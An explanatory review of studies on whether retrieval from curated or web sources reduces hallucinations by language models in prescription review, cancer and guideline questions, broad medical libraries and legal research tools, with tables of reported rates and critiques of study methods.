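This matters most for the 16 interactions missing from the inserts, because an insert can leave out a real interaction. *Agreement of Different Drug-Drug Interaction Checkers for Proton Pump Inhibitors* compared five reference tools on the class of drugs that includes omeprazole. Two listed a severe interaction between omeprazole and methadone, while the other three did not list it at all. *Insufficient correctness of package inserts for psychotropic drugs in Germany* found numerous differences between inserts for the same active ingredient. If Qwen's output included a real interaction that the insert left out, the pharmacists might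 have counted it as a hallucination, and adding the insert might have made the model omit it.

The pharmacists could also consult clinical guidance, which limits this problem, and in China the insert is legally binding, so departing from it matters in itself. The experiment is strong evidence that the inserts made the model's reviews agree better with them, but weaker evidence that all the statements that disappeared were medically false.

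An alert can also follow the insert and still be wrong. The system raised false alarms on 15 prescriptions but hallucinated on only 10, so at least 5 of the false alarms involved no hallucination. In an example Zhu and colleagues give, their own system flagged saline because its insert lists no matching indication. Hospitals routinely use saline to dissolve drugs and flush drip lines, but inserts do not list these uses.

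Splitting an insert into fields can also leave things out. Rayeed and colleagues searched American drug labels for contraindications recorded in a medical database. The "Contraindications" section named 2.6% of them, and the whole label named 22.9%. Both figures are low partly because the database often names a narrower form of a disease than the label does. Many of those named elsewhere in the label were in the warnings, and the Shanghai knowledge base has no separate field for general warnings. Replacing passages from Wikipedia and research abstracts with the drug's label raised the accuracy of three small models on contraindication questions by 15.8 percentage points when the label named the right condition, but lowered it by 4.9 points when the label did not.

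Package inserts don't contain the patient's history, and the Shanghai system receives the patient's age, sex, diagnosis and current prescription, but not allergies, earlier medicines or kidney function. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) found that models working on British patient records failed to adjust for the individual patient, misunderstood how care works in practice and made factual errors. Zhu and colleagues' system flags missing patient data. If a rule depends on kidney function and the record has no test result, the system informs the pharmacist that the result is missing and gives no verdict.

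The results may also differ elsewhere, because the study tested one small model at one hospital. About 29% of the sampled prescriptions were inappropriate, and 62 of the system's 77 alerts (81%) were right. If only 5% were inappropriate and the system performed equally well, about 35% of its alerts would be right, and busy pharmacists might start to ignore them. Retrieval from similar documents has helped less in another task. In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, Silveira Nogueira Reis and colleagues (2026) asked 62 health professionals to rate instructions written for patients. Llama 3.1 8B's instructions had a median score of 66.5 without patient leaflets and 79.9 with them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Instructions that could lead a patient to misuse the medicine were about as common with the leaflets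 as without them.

Liu and colleagues argue that exact matching is more reliable than similarity search when the drug is already known. This is plausible, but they did not run a similarity search on the 213 prescriptions. They compared giving the model inserts with giving it none, and a similarity search that found the same inserts would have given the model the same text.

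## Patient and guideline questions answered from curated medical sources

The Shanghai hospital gave its model either checked drug information or none, so its experiment can't separate the benefit of a checked source from the benefit of having any source. Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025) addressed this in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* by also testing a chatbot that retrieves ordinary web pages.

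### Cancer questions with three kinds of source

The researchers built six chatbots by giving each of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, content from the Cancer Information Service, the top ten websites from a Google search, or no documents. The Cancer Information Service is a website run by Japan's National Cancer Center, and medical professionals write and review its content before publication. Both models were old when the paper appeared in September 2025 and are now several generations behind, so the differences between the three setups matter more than the exact rates.

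The researchers wrote 62 questions in Japanese. They based 31 on the service's own pages and 31 on Yahoo! Answers posts about topics they had confirmed the service did not cover. The questions included which mushroom works best against cancer and which hospital in a district of Sapporo to choose for bile duct cancer. They prompted the model to say that it didn't know rather than make up an answer. Each chatbot answered each question once.

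Nishisako and a second author, a physician who settled doubtful cases, looked for hallucinations. They counted invented names, false claims, and confident claims that lacked medical evidence. The last group made up about a third of the total.

| Source and model | Covered: no hallucination | Covered: hallucination | Covered: declined | Not covered: no hallucination | Not covered: hallucination | Not covered: declined |
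|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated service, GPT-4 | 22 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| Curated service, GPT-3.5 | 28 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| Google, GPT-4 | 12 | 2 | 17 | 10 | 6 | 15 |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 25 | 3 | 3 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| No documents, GPT-4 | 19 | 12 | 0 | 20 | 11 | 0 |
| No documents, GPT-3.5 | 16 | 15 | 0 | 21 | 10 | 0 |

(The answers without a hallucination include some vague ones.)

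Across all 62 questions, GPT-4 hallucinated on 0% with the curated service, 13% with Google and 37% with no documents. The rates for GPT-3.5 were 3%, 23% and 40%.

On the covered questions, the curated chatbots hallucinated twice in 62 attempts and the Google chatbots five times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference was clearer in the number of answers without a hallucination, which was 50 for the curated chatbots and 37 for the Google chatbots. The other 17 Google hallucinations came on questions that the curated service did not cover, where the curated chatbots always declined to answer. Much of the curated source's safety therefore came from its not covering those topics. For example, it had no page about cancer-fighting mushrooms, so the model declined, as instructed.

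Web search did much less to prevent hallucinations on these questions. Half of GPT-3.5's answers with Google contained a hallucination (11 of 22), compared with about a third with no documents (10 of 31). GPT-4 hallucinated in 6 of 16 answers with Google and 11 of 31 with no documents. Search reduced the number of GPT-4's hallucinations only because the model answered less often, and it did not reduce GPT-3.5's at all.

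Nishisako and colleagues suspect that the web pages contained misinformation, but they did not check. Some of the errors may instead have come from the models, since GPT-4 recommended the turkey tail mushroom both with Google and with no documents.

### Fewer inventions and fewer answers

On the uncovered questions, the chatbots without documents gave 20 and 21 answers that contained no hallucination, while the curated chatbots gave none. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how much harm a false answer does. Suppose an answer without a hallucination earns one point, a refusal earns nothing, and a hallucination costs c points. The scores over all 62 questions are then:

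- GPT-4 with no documents: 39 − 23c
- GPT-3.5 with the curated service: 28 − 2c
- GPT-4 with the curated service: 22

If hallucinations carry no penalty, the chatbot without documents scores highest. With a penalty of 1 point per hallucination, the scores are 16, 26 and 22, and with a penalty of 5 points they are −76, 18 and 22. Kalai and colleagues propose this kind of scoring for benchmarks. For a patient choosing a treatment, one false answer probably does more harm than several refusals, which favours the curated service. However, the researchers chose to make half the questions uncovered, and a different share would change the scores.

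Some refusals were also unnecessary. With the curated service, GPT-4 declined 9 of the 31 questions the service covered, while GPT-3.5 declined one. Nishisako and colleagues suggest that errors in retrieval or in how they stored the pages caused these refusals. But both models used the same stored pages, so a missing passage can't easily explain the difference. GPT-4 may have applied the instruction more strictly.

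A refusal can still help the user. Of the 116 refusals in the experiment, 18 added some information. For example, when asked about hospitals in Sapporo, GPT-3.5 with the curated service found nothing in the retrieved text but suggested a cancer support centre whose staff could help find one. GPT-4, given no documents, listed hospitals, including one that does not exist.

### One guideline and five models

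The cancer chatbots relied on a website for the public, whereas Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, used the German guideline for specialists on cancer of the oral cavity. Twenty-four medical societies and organisations developed the guideline. The researchers wrote 50 questions on topics from risk factors to follow-up care and took the reference answers from the guideline.

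In a first round, three surgeons rated the answers for accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5. A version of GPT-5 with the guideline averaged 3.80, and four open models without it averaged between 2.54 and 2.86. But GPT-5 might have scored higher even without the guideline. Another GPT-5 system, which searched the scientific literature instead, averaged 3.50, which was not statistically significantly different from 3.80.

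The researchers then ran a self-controlled experiment. Five models answered the same questions under the same instructions, once from memory and once with five guideline passages in the prompt. Each model was compared with itself, so its general ability can't explain a consistent difference between the two conditions. To choose the passages, software combined a keyword search with a vector search, and a second model picked the best five from the top 20. The right passage was among the five 92% of the time.

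Claude Sonnet 5, whose developer had no other model in the test, judged the responses without being told which condition they came from. It received the question, the reference answer and the response, and flagged a hallucination if a claim contradicted the reference or established knowledge, or if the response made up specific details. Because the judge did not see the retrieved passages, its flags measure false claims rather than claims the passages did not support.

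| Model | Accuracy without guideline | Accuracy with guideline | Hallucinations without guideline | Hallucinations with guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 36% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 58% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.18 | 4.48 | 28% | 4% |

Overall, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 42% to 4%, and accuracy rose by 0.64 points. On 25 further questions about the same guideline, hallucinations fell from 32% to 1%. In a pilot with 20 questions on a second guideline, about jaw damage linked to drugs that slow bone loss, they fell from 40% to 4%. Both guidelines belong to the same specialty, so the pilot provides little evidence about other specialties.

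Accuracy rose most in the three weaker models, and the gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were not statistically significant. Part of this pattern comes from the scale, since GPT-5 started at 4.18 out of 5 and could gain at most 0.82 points. Mistral gained 0.94 points, 59% of its possible gain, and GPT-5 gained 0.30, or 37%, which is a smaller gap than the raw gains suggest. On the 25 further questions, DeepSeek and Mistral both gained 1.24 points. Retrieval may well help weaker models more, but this experiment doesn't establish that it does.

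The remaining errors came partly from retrieval. When the researchers gave DeepSeek the correct guideline section directly, its accuracy rose to 4.96 and the judge found no hallucinations. They tried this with only one model.

### Limits of the automated judge

The researchers relied on an automated judge because they could not hide the conditions from the surgeons. Even after software removed the citations from the answers, the surgeons were right 98.5% of the time about which ones used the guideline. The surgeons' ratings may therefore reflect what they expected of retrieval.

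But the researchers then validated the judge against the same surgeons, and its accuracy scores were within one point of theirs 95.7% of the time. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement doesn't rule out a shared preference for answers that read like a guideline.

Retrieval shortened the average answer from 484 words to 264, so automated judges' tendency to favour long answers can't explain the result. Shorter answers make fewer claims that could be false, but the fall in hallucinations remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

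The absolute rates are much less certain. In the first round, the surgeons found hallucinations in 1.3% of Mistral's answers, while the judge's rate for Mistral without the guideline was 36%. The surgeons also found more hallucinations from the GPT-5 system with the guideline (7.3%) than from three of the four open models without it. The surgeons and the judge were given similar definitions, so wording alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The surgeons' standards also shifted between rounds, and they raised the GPT-5 system's accuracy score from 3.80 to 4.78 when they graded it again. Vollmer and colleagues treat the judge's hallucination rates as replacing the first-round figures.

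The judge flagged 106 of 250 answers (42%) without the guideline and 10 of 250 with it, and the rate fell in every model. Retrieval therefore very probably reduced how often answers contradicted the guideline. But the 42% is a poor guide to how often these models give dangerous advice, because 17 of the 50 questions asked about the strength of a recommendation or its evidence, and the prompt encouraged models to state such grades. A model without the guideline has little basis for these grades, and a wrong guess counts as a hallucination even if the medical advice is sound.

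### Contrast media and antibiotics

Two smaller studies gave opposite impressions of retrieval. The favourable one, *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation* (Wada, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025), used 100 made-up consultations about iodine-based contrast media, which patients receive to make organs and blood vessels visible in a scan. A radiologist who did not know which system had produced each answer looked for errors that could change a patient's care. Llama 3.2 11B, a small open model, made such errors in 8 consultations without retrieval and in none with it.

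In one case, the model recommended a total of 5 to 10 millilitres of contrast medium for a three-year-old weighing 15 kilograms. With retrieval, it used the rule of 1.5 to 2 millilitres per kilogram and recommended 22.5 to 30 millilitres. Other errors were omissions, which most definitions of hallucination would not count. For example, the model failed to mention the risk of a thyroid crisis in a patient with an overactive thyroid.

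After zero errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, because a system with that rate would have a 5% chance of making none. The three larger commercial models in the test also made no such errors, without retrieval, and the radiologist ranked all three above Llama with retrieval. A hospital that could use any model would have done at least as well by choosing a stronger one as by adding retrieval, but Wada and colleagues wanted a model that could run without sending patient data outside the hospital.

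Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues (2025) report the unfavourable result in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*. They tested models on which dental patients need antibiotics to prevent a dangerous heart infection. They gave the models passages from the American Heart Association's 2021 guideline and asked 28 true-or-false questions, five times each. For three models, they compared the results with those from their own earlier study without retrieval. Accuracy fell in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and stayed at 78.6% in GPT-4o. When the prompt began "You are an experienced dentist", accuracy fell only in Claude and rose in the other two.

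None of these changes was statistically significant, but the test may have been unable to detect any. It appears to compare five runs with five runs. If all five changed in the same direction, the p-value would be 2/2^5, or 0.0625, which is the lowest possible and still above the usual threshold of 0.05. Adding the sentence about the dentist raised the accuracy of another model, Grok 3 beta, from 74.3% to 90.0%, but that change was not significant either.

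The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Contrast media | Antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers counted | Errors that could change care | Correct true-or-false answers |
| Model without retrieval | Tested alongside | Taken from an earlier study |
| Models compared | One small open model | Three large commercial models |
| Source | 66 question-and-answer entries for this task | One guideline, split by software into 117 passages |
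| Search | Meaning and keywords | Meaning only |

The scoring may matter most, because Rewthamrongsris and colleagues counted a refusal or an expression of uncertainty as a wrong answer. In the cancer study, GPT-4 with the curated service never hallucinated on the covered questions but declined 9 of them, and all 9 would have counted as errors under this scoring. The lowest score in the antibiotics study also suggests that refusals were partly responsible, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet with retrieval was right only 42.1% of the time, and random guessing would score about 50%. The published results do not separate refusals from false answers, so this is a guess.

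The sources also differed in form. A model drafted the contrast-media entries from guidelines and hospital protocols, and two radiologists revised them. Each entry was already a question with its answer. The heart guideline puts much of its key information, including the antibiotic doses, in tables, which automatic splitting can break up. But splitting doesn't have to cause a decline, since Vollmer and colleagues also split their guideline with software and saw gains in every model. Their search method was more elaborate, though.

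Rewthamrongsris and colleagues suggest that large models probably learned the heart guideline in training, which would leave retrieval little to add. The contrast-media study fits this, since the commercial models made no serious errors without retrieval. To find out which difference matters, researchers would have to change one at a time, for example by giving the same models the heart guideline as hand-written questions and answers.

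In *Re*, a letter about the antibiotics study, Mourão and Juliasse (2026) object that overall accuracy does not show which errors are dangerous. If a model fails to recommend antibiotics for a patient with an artificial heart valve, the patient could develop a life-threatening infection. If it recommends antibiotics for a low-risk patient, the likely harm is much smaller, but both errors lower accuracy equally.

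Mourão and Juliasse also criticize a pilot in which ten dental students and trainees answered the questions alone and later with DeepSeek Reasoner and retrieval. With the chatbot, undergraduates' average accuracy fell from 82.9% to 79.3%, postgraduates' rose from 85.0% to 86.4%, and both groups took about 70% longer. They note that nobody received the guideline without a chatbot, so the pilot can't show whether reading it would have worked better.

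### What systematic reviews conclude

Reviews of this research find many positive results and few strong tests. Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, examined 44 studies published up to April 2025, 18 of them on retrieval. They rated 11 of the 44 as high quality, 26 as moderate and 7 as low. They report that retrieval reduced hallucinations by 30% to 50%, a range taken from individual studies rather than a pooled estimate. The studies measured different things, and Basu and Huynh warn that positive results are more likely to be published.

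Their review also lists ServiceNow's workflow experiment among its examples of retrieval for health care, although that experiment had nothing to do with medicine.

*Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) covers 21 sources from a search of work published up to July 2026. Only 5 were empirical studies, and the rest were reviews, conceptual papers or opinion pieces. Heydari and Alavi conclude that differing definitions of hallucination make it hard to compare studies or judge remedies, a problem that also affects the experiments above.

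*Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how researchers test these systems. It reviews 157 health-care studies of retrieval and records what each one measured, but does not grade their quality.

| What the study did | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Tested only outside clinical work | 89% |
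| Measured retrieval separately from the answers | 30% |
| Formally assessed safety | 29% |
| Checked whether the retrieved text supported the answers | 26% |
| Tested how the system handles conflicting evidence | 6% |

Of the 94 studies with human raters, 28% reported how far the raters agreed, and 37% of the 41 studies with an automated judge reported any step to guard against bias in the judge. Vollmer and colleagues did better than most on these points because they measured retrieval separately, reported agreement between raters and disclosed that blinding had failed.

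Only two of the 157 studies followed a system prospectively in clinical use, and only a small share tested conflicting evidence. The lack of such tests matters less for a single guideline, because disagreements are usually settled before it is published, than for a library of mixed sources, such as the one that experts evaluated with 200 medical questions.

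## Two hundred medical questions answered from a broad library

Vollmer and colleagues' software searched only one guideline and found the right passage for 92% of the questions. Searching a whole medical library is much harder. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, gave two models passages from such a library and found that the models' answers became slightly less accurate and less complete.

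The library contained 23.9 million articles from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and 29.9 million Wikipedia passages on all kinds of subjects. It also had 723,000 passages from clinical guidelines, 301,000 from StatPearls (peer-reviewed articles for medical education) and 126,000 from textbooks. Wikipedia made up more than half of the entries, and guidelines about 1%.

Half of the 200 questions came from real patients using an online consultation service. The other half imitated the United States medical licensing exam, whose questions describe a patient's history and symptoms in detail. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B each answered every question twice, once without retrieved passages and once with the 16 passages that the retriever ranked highest, which gave 800 answers.

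Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgements about the passages and answers. Of these, 30,800 came from checking each question's 16 passages against its essential statements, the facts that a complete answer has to include. There were 1,925 such statements across all the questions. People had already marked them for the patients' questions, and GPT-4o extracted them from the published explanations for the exam questions.

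### What the retriever found

| | Patient questions | Exam questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages among the top 16 | 28% | 15% | 22% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Essential statements that the passages supported | 40% | 26% | 33% |

A passage counted as relevant only if it supported at least part of an essential statement. The 78% of passages counted as irrelevant could therefore include useful background on the right disease.

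For the question "Is poison ivy contagious between people?", the retriever returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy and a 1992 film of the same name. Llama then described the character. A collection of clinical guidelines would not have contained those passages. *Challenge-Aware Knowledge Recruitment with Meta-Agent Supervision for Medical Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports leaving Wikipedia out of a similar library after a preliminary test in which it added noise without improving accuracy.

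Exam questions did worse, probably because they contain so much detail. The retriever turns the whole case into a single vector, and a patient's age, medical history and minor symptoms can obscure the one clue that matters.

### Which passages the models cited

The experts then matched the references in each answer to the retrieved passages. GPT-4o cited an average of 4.4 retrieved passages per answer, of which 1.8 were relevant. Its precision (the share of cited passages that were relevant) was 41%, and its recall (the share of relevant passages that it cited) was 49%. Llama cited fewer passages, with a precision of 43% and a recall of 27%.

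Choosing passages at random would give a precision of about 22%, so both models could partly tell which ones were useful. They still cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. (A model can also use a passage without citing it, or cite one it did not use, so these figures are an imperfect measure of what influenced the answer.)

Both models also added references that were not among the retrieved passages. These made up 10% of GPT-4o's references and 38% of Llama's. Kim and colleagues searched online but could not find 13% of GPT-4o's additions and 77% of Llama's, many of which had made-up titles or authors. They therefore could not trace about 29% of all Llama's references, even though the model had 16 real passages to cite.

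### The effect on the answers

The table shows how each measure changed when the models received the passages, in percentage points.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no factual error | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Statements that were correct | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers with every essential statement | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Essential statements included | −0.4 | −5.4 |

All eight changes are negative, but they come from the same answers, so they are not independent evidence. The largest is in GPT-4o's error-free answers, which fell from 68% to 62%, a net loss of 12 out of 200. Under McNemar's test, which the Shanghai study used for its prescriptions, a net loss of 12 is statistically significant only if at most 31 answers in total switched between right and wrong.

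Some of those changes may also be random. Kim and colleagues ran GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.8 and Llama at 1.0, because greedy decoding often produced answers that broke the required citation format. They generated only one answer per question in each condition, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the passages from that of random sampling.

The experts often disagreed about what was true. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.51 for factuality, compared with 0.74 for completeness and 0.76 for the relevance of passages. Kim and colleagues argue that the comparison between conditions is still reliable because the same expert judged all four answers to a question. This accounts for some experts being stricter than others, but an expert can also be inconsistent from one answer to the next. The experiment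 gives good evidence that retrieval from this library did not help these two models, and weaker evidence that it harmed them.

The completeness results help show what went wrong. When none of the passages supported an essential statement, GPT-4o included it 62.1% of the time, down from 64.2% without retrieval, and Llama included it 44.8% of the time, down from 51.3%. With retrieval, the models left out some facts they had previously supplied from memory. The passages supported only a third of the essential statements, so this drop applied to the other two thirds.

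When a passage supported a statement and the model cited it, GPT-4o's rate rose from 68.2% to 71.7% and Llama's from 50.5% to 56.9%. These increases probably overstate the benefit of good evidence, because a model that cites a passage is likely to be stating what the passage contains.

### Filtering passages and rewriting queries

Kim and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a filter, a second copy of Llama that decided whether each passage supported an answer to the question. After training on 3,200 passages the experts had labelled, it kept 66% of the relevant passages, and 59% of the passages it kept were relevant. Without that training, the figures were 57% and 48%.

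The second remedy changes the search query. The model first works through the question from memory, and the retriever then searches for text similar to that reasoning instead of the original question. On one set of exam questions, this raised the share of passages the filter marked as relevant from 13% to 32%. However, a wrong first diagnosis may lead the search to evidence about the wrong disease.

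The researchers tested both remedies on multiple-choice questions from five medical benchmarks. These are Llama's scores on four of them, with 32 passages:

| Benchmark | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Retrieval with both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 63.6% | 74.0% |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 73.8% | 73.8% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (medical subjects) | 62.0% | 64.2% | 63.1% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 64.8% |

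The largest gain the paper reports is 12 points on MedMCQA, but ordinary retrieval accounts for 9.2 of them. The remedies made a much bigger difference on MedQA, where ordinary retrieval had lowered the score. On the hardest benchmark, MedXpertQA, Llama's score rose from 13.6% to 21.8% at best. GPT-4o gained up to 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA, but nothing on the other three benchmarks, where it already scored 86% to 93%.

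The researchers tried six settings for the number of passages on the test questions themselves, and these headline gains come from the best one. A hospital that had to choose a setting in advance might gain less. The benchmark questions also have fixed options, so the results don't show whether the remedies would make a written answer to a patient more factual.

Another approach is to search the most trusted sources first. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on Llama 3.1 8B that answers from memory if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise it searches sites trusted for the subject, then the open web, and returns an apology if neither supports an answer. On questions about who held a certain post between two dates, an automated judge preferred its answers to those of Llama alone in 83.7% of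 cases. But the system still tended to answer questions with a false premise instead of pointing out the mistake.

### Other models and repeated searches

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B both date from 2024, and several generations of models have followed them. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. It extends the finding to more models and sources, but it also used older models, so it doesn't show whether the finding holds for newer ones. The researchers gave five open models passages from PubMed, medical textbooks, an archive of physicians' replies to patients, or Yahoo Answers.

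On multiple-choice questions, retrieval lowered average accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and source. Mistral 7B lost the most, falling from 75.7% to between 68.6% and 72.3%. Llama 3.1 70B had the only two gains, both of half a point or less. For written answers, the changes were mostly small, and posts from Yahoo Answers did about as well as textbooks. That comparison is a weak test of whether curated sources help, because the score measured how many words an answer shared with a reference answer, and a false answer can share most of them.

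Reviews of the wider literature are more favourable. *RAG-X* (2026) cites meta-analyses in which retrieval multiplied the odds of good performance on medical tasks by 1.35. An improvement of that size would raise a model's accuracy from 60% to about 67%. This average may combine broad libraries with much narrower sources. For example, several of the 29 medical systems that Kim and colleagues surveyed search only clinical guidelines.

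An agent can search again if its first search fails, but search agents have had mixed results. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed between two versions of a guideline. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 85.3% with one search agent and fell to 76.6% with another. In one case, a model gave the wrong answer even though the agent had found the right guideline.

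Questions like these are difficult to answer from a broad library because it can hold both the old and new versions of a guideline. The two may differ in a single drug or dose, so their vectors will be almost the same. A hospital that keeps only the current version avoids this problem.

Training can make an agent better at searching. In *AgenticRag-R1* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 84% on MedQA without search and 79% when given a standard prompt to alternate between reasoning and searching. After training on how to search, it scored 87%. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) describes an agent that agreed with experts on 79.6% of questions about cancer patients, compared with 75.4% for a simpler system that also searched repeatedly. But that agent searched each patient's own records, which are much smaller than a medical library and far more likely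 to contain the answer.

### Why a model errs with documents in front of it

Irrelevant text can distract a model from a passage that contains the answer. To test this, Nourbakhsh and colleagues selected 100 research questions with the answers "yes", "no" or "maybe" whose retrieved passages contained enough information, according to an automated judge. They then mixed in 20 unrelated documents. The table shows accuracy when a keyword search supplied the passages.

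| Model | No retrieval | Relevant passages | Relevant passages and 20 unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 58% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 66% | 26% |
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 51% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41% | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38% | 35% | 25% |

With the unrelated documents, every model did worse than with no retrieval, and worse than the 33% expected from random guessing. Every model also did worse than with no retrieval when the unrelated documents came from the three other search methods. Testing with twenty unrelated documents is less extreme than it may seem, because in the 200-question study an average of 12 or 13 of the 16 passages were irrelevant by the experts' standard.

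The two Qwen models did not improve even when given relevant passages. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that models make poor use of evidence, but acknowledge that they did not measure this directly.

A model may also become too willing to answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a set of passages sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The definition doesn't require the passages to be true, so that software can apply it without knowing the right answer.

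Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less often when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and for GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. Part of this drop is intended, because the models also gave more correct answers. But when the passages were insufficient, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest this may be because having any text on the subject makes a model more confident, though they did not test this separately.

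Refusing whenever the passages are insufficient would be too strict, since the models still answered between 35% and 62% of such questions correctly. They had learned some of the answers in training and could guess others or work them out from partial information. Joren and colleagues therefore decided when a model should answer by combining its own confidence with a smaller model's assessment of whether the passages were sufficient. For Gemini, GPT and Gemma, this raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10%.

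Even sufficient passages do not guarantee a right answer, partly because what the model learned in training still affects its choice of words. Suppose that training alone gives an old legal rule a score of 3 and its replacement a score of 1, and that a retrieved passage raises the replacement's score to 2.5. If these are the only two options, the model still outputs the old rule 62% of the time at a temperature of 1, and every time with greedy decoding. Real models don't simply add the two influences together, but a fact that appears thousands of times in the training data can outweigh one passage in the prompt. Researchers can test for this by replacing a name in a passage with a false one and checking which name the model outputs.

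The opposite error occurred in the 200-question study. GPT-4o correctly judged a patient's prolactin level of 28 nanograms per millilitre normal when it answered from memory. With retrieval, it called the level abnormal, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25, which did not fit the case in the question. Telling the model always to follow its sources would help with the outdated legal rule but would make errors like this one more likely.

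### Legal research tools

Lawyers have used retrieval systems built on far more carefully edited sources than Wikipedia. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. More than 650 lawyers write and edit the material that Ask Practical Law AI draws on. The study appeared in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025.

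The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them before the test, so they could not favour questions that made the products fail. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular court or date, 30 asked for simple facts about a case, and 22 contained a false premise. An answer counted as a hallucination if it made a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

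The three products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 did without documents. Westlaw's tool had the highest rate, nearly twice that of the others, and answered 42% of the questions accurately. Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%, either refusing or not citing sources for its main claims. It also hallucinated on at least 17% of all the questions, so more than two fifths of its complete answers contained a hallucination.

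LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". This could be true in the narrow sense that every link leads to a real document, but the document may not support the claim it is cited for. Magesh and colleagues call an answer with such a citation misgrounded. In their simplest example, an answer correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about something else. A reader would have to know the case or open it to see the error.

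Similarity search can produce this kind of mistake. When asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI cited *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by a different judge. The retriever probably matched it because the text repeats the word "judge" and the plaintiff's surname is Luther. An exact-match search of a judge-name field would have found nothing.

In another example, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law by applying the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The tool linked to a different case, which is still valid but describes the *Casey* standard. (This example came from a trial before the main test and is not part of the results.) The answer could pass a faithfulness check, because the linked text describes the standard. To find the error, a lawyer would have to read the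 case and know that the law had changed. Magesh and colleagues argue that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases, which a lawyer can detect by looking them up.

### Later tests with web search

LexisNexis released a new version of its tool after the test in April 2024, so these rates don't describe its current product. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) took most of its legal questions from Magesh and colleagues' study but gave them to general-purpose models, with and without web search. It also included questions about medical guidelines and scientific research. The models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and a claim counted as a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not support it.

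| Model | Legal | Medical guidelines | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% |

The hallucination rates without search are high partly because the models had to recall both a fact and a source that states it. A true claim with a wrong reference counted as a hallucination. Search helped a lot with medical guidelines and research but much less with law, where GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with search than without it.

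These are shares of claims, while Magesh and colleagues counted whole answers, so the legal results of the two studies can't be compared directly. If each claim independently had a 33% chance of being a hallucination, 86% of five-claim answers would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster in certain answers, so the real figure would be lower.

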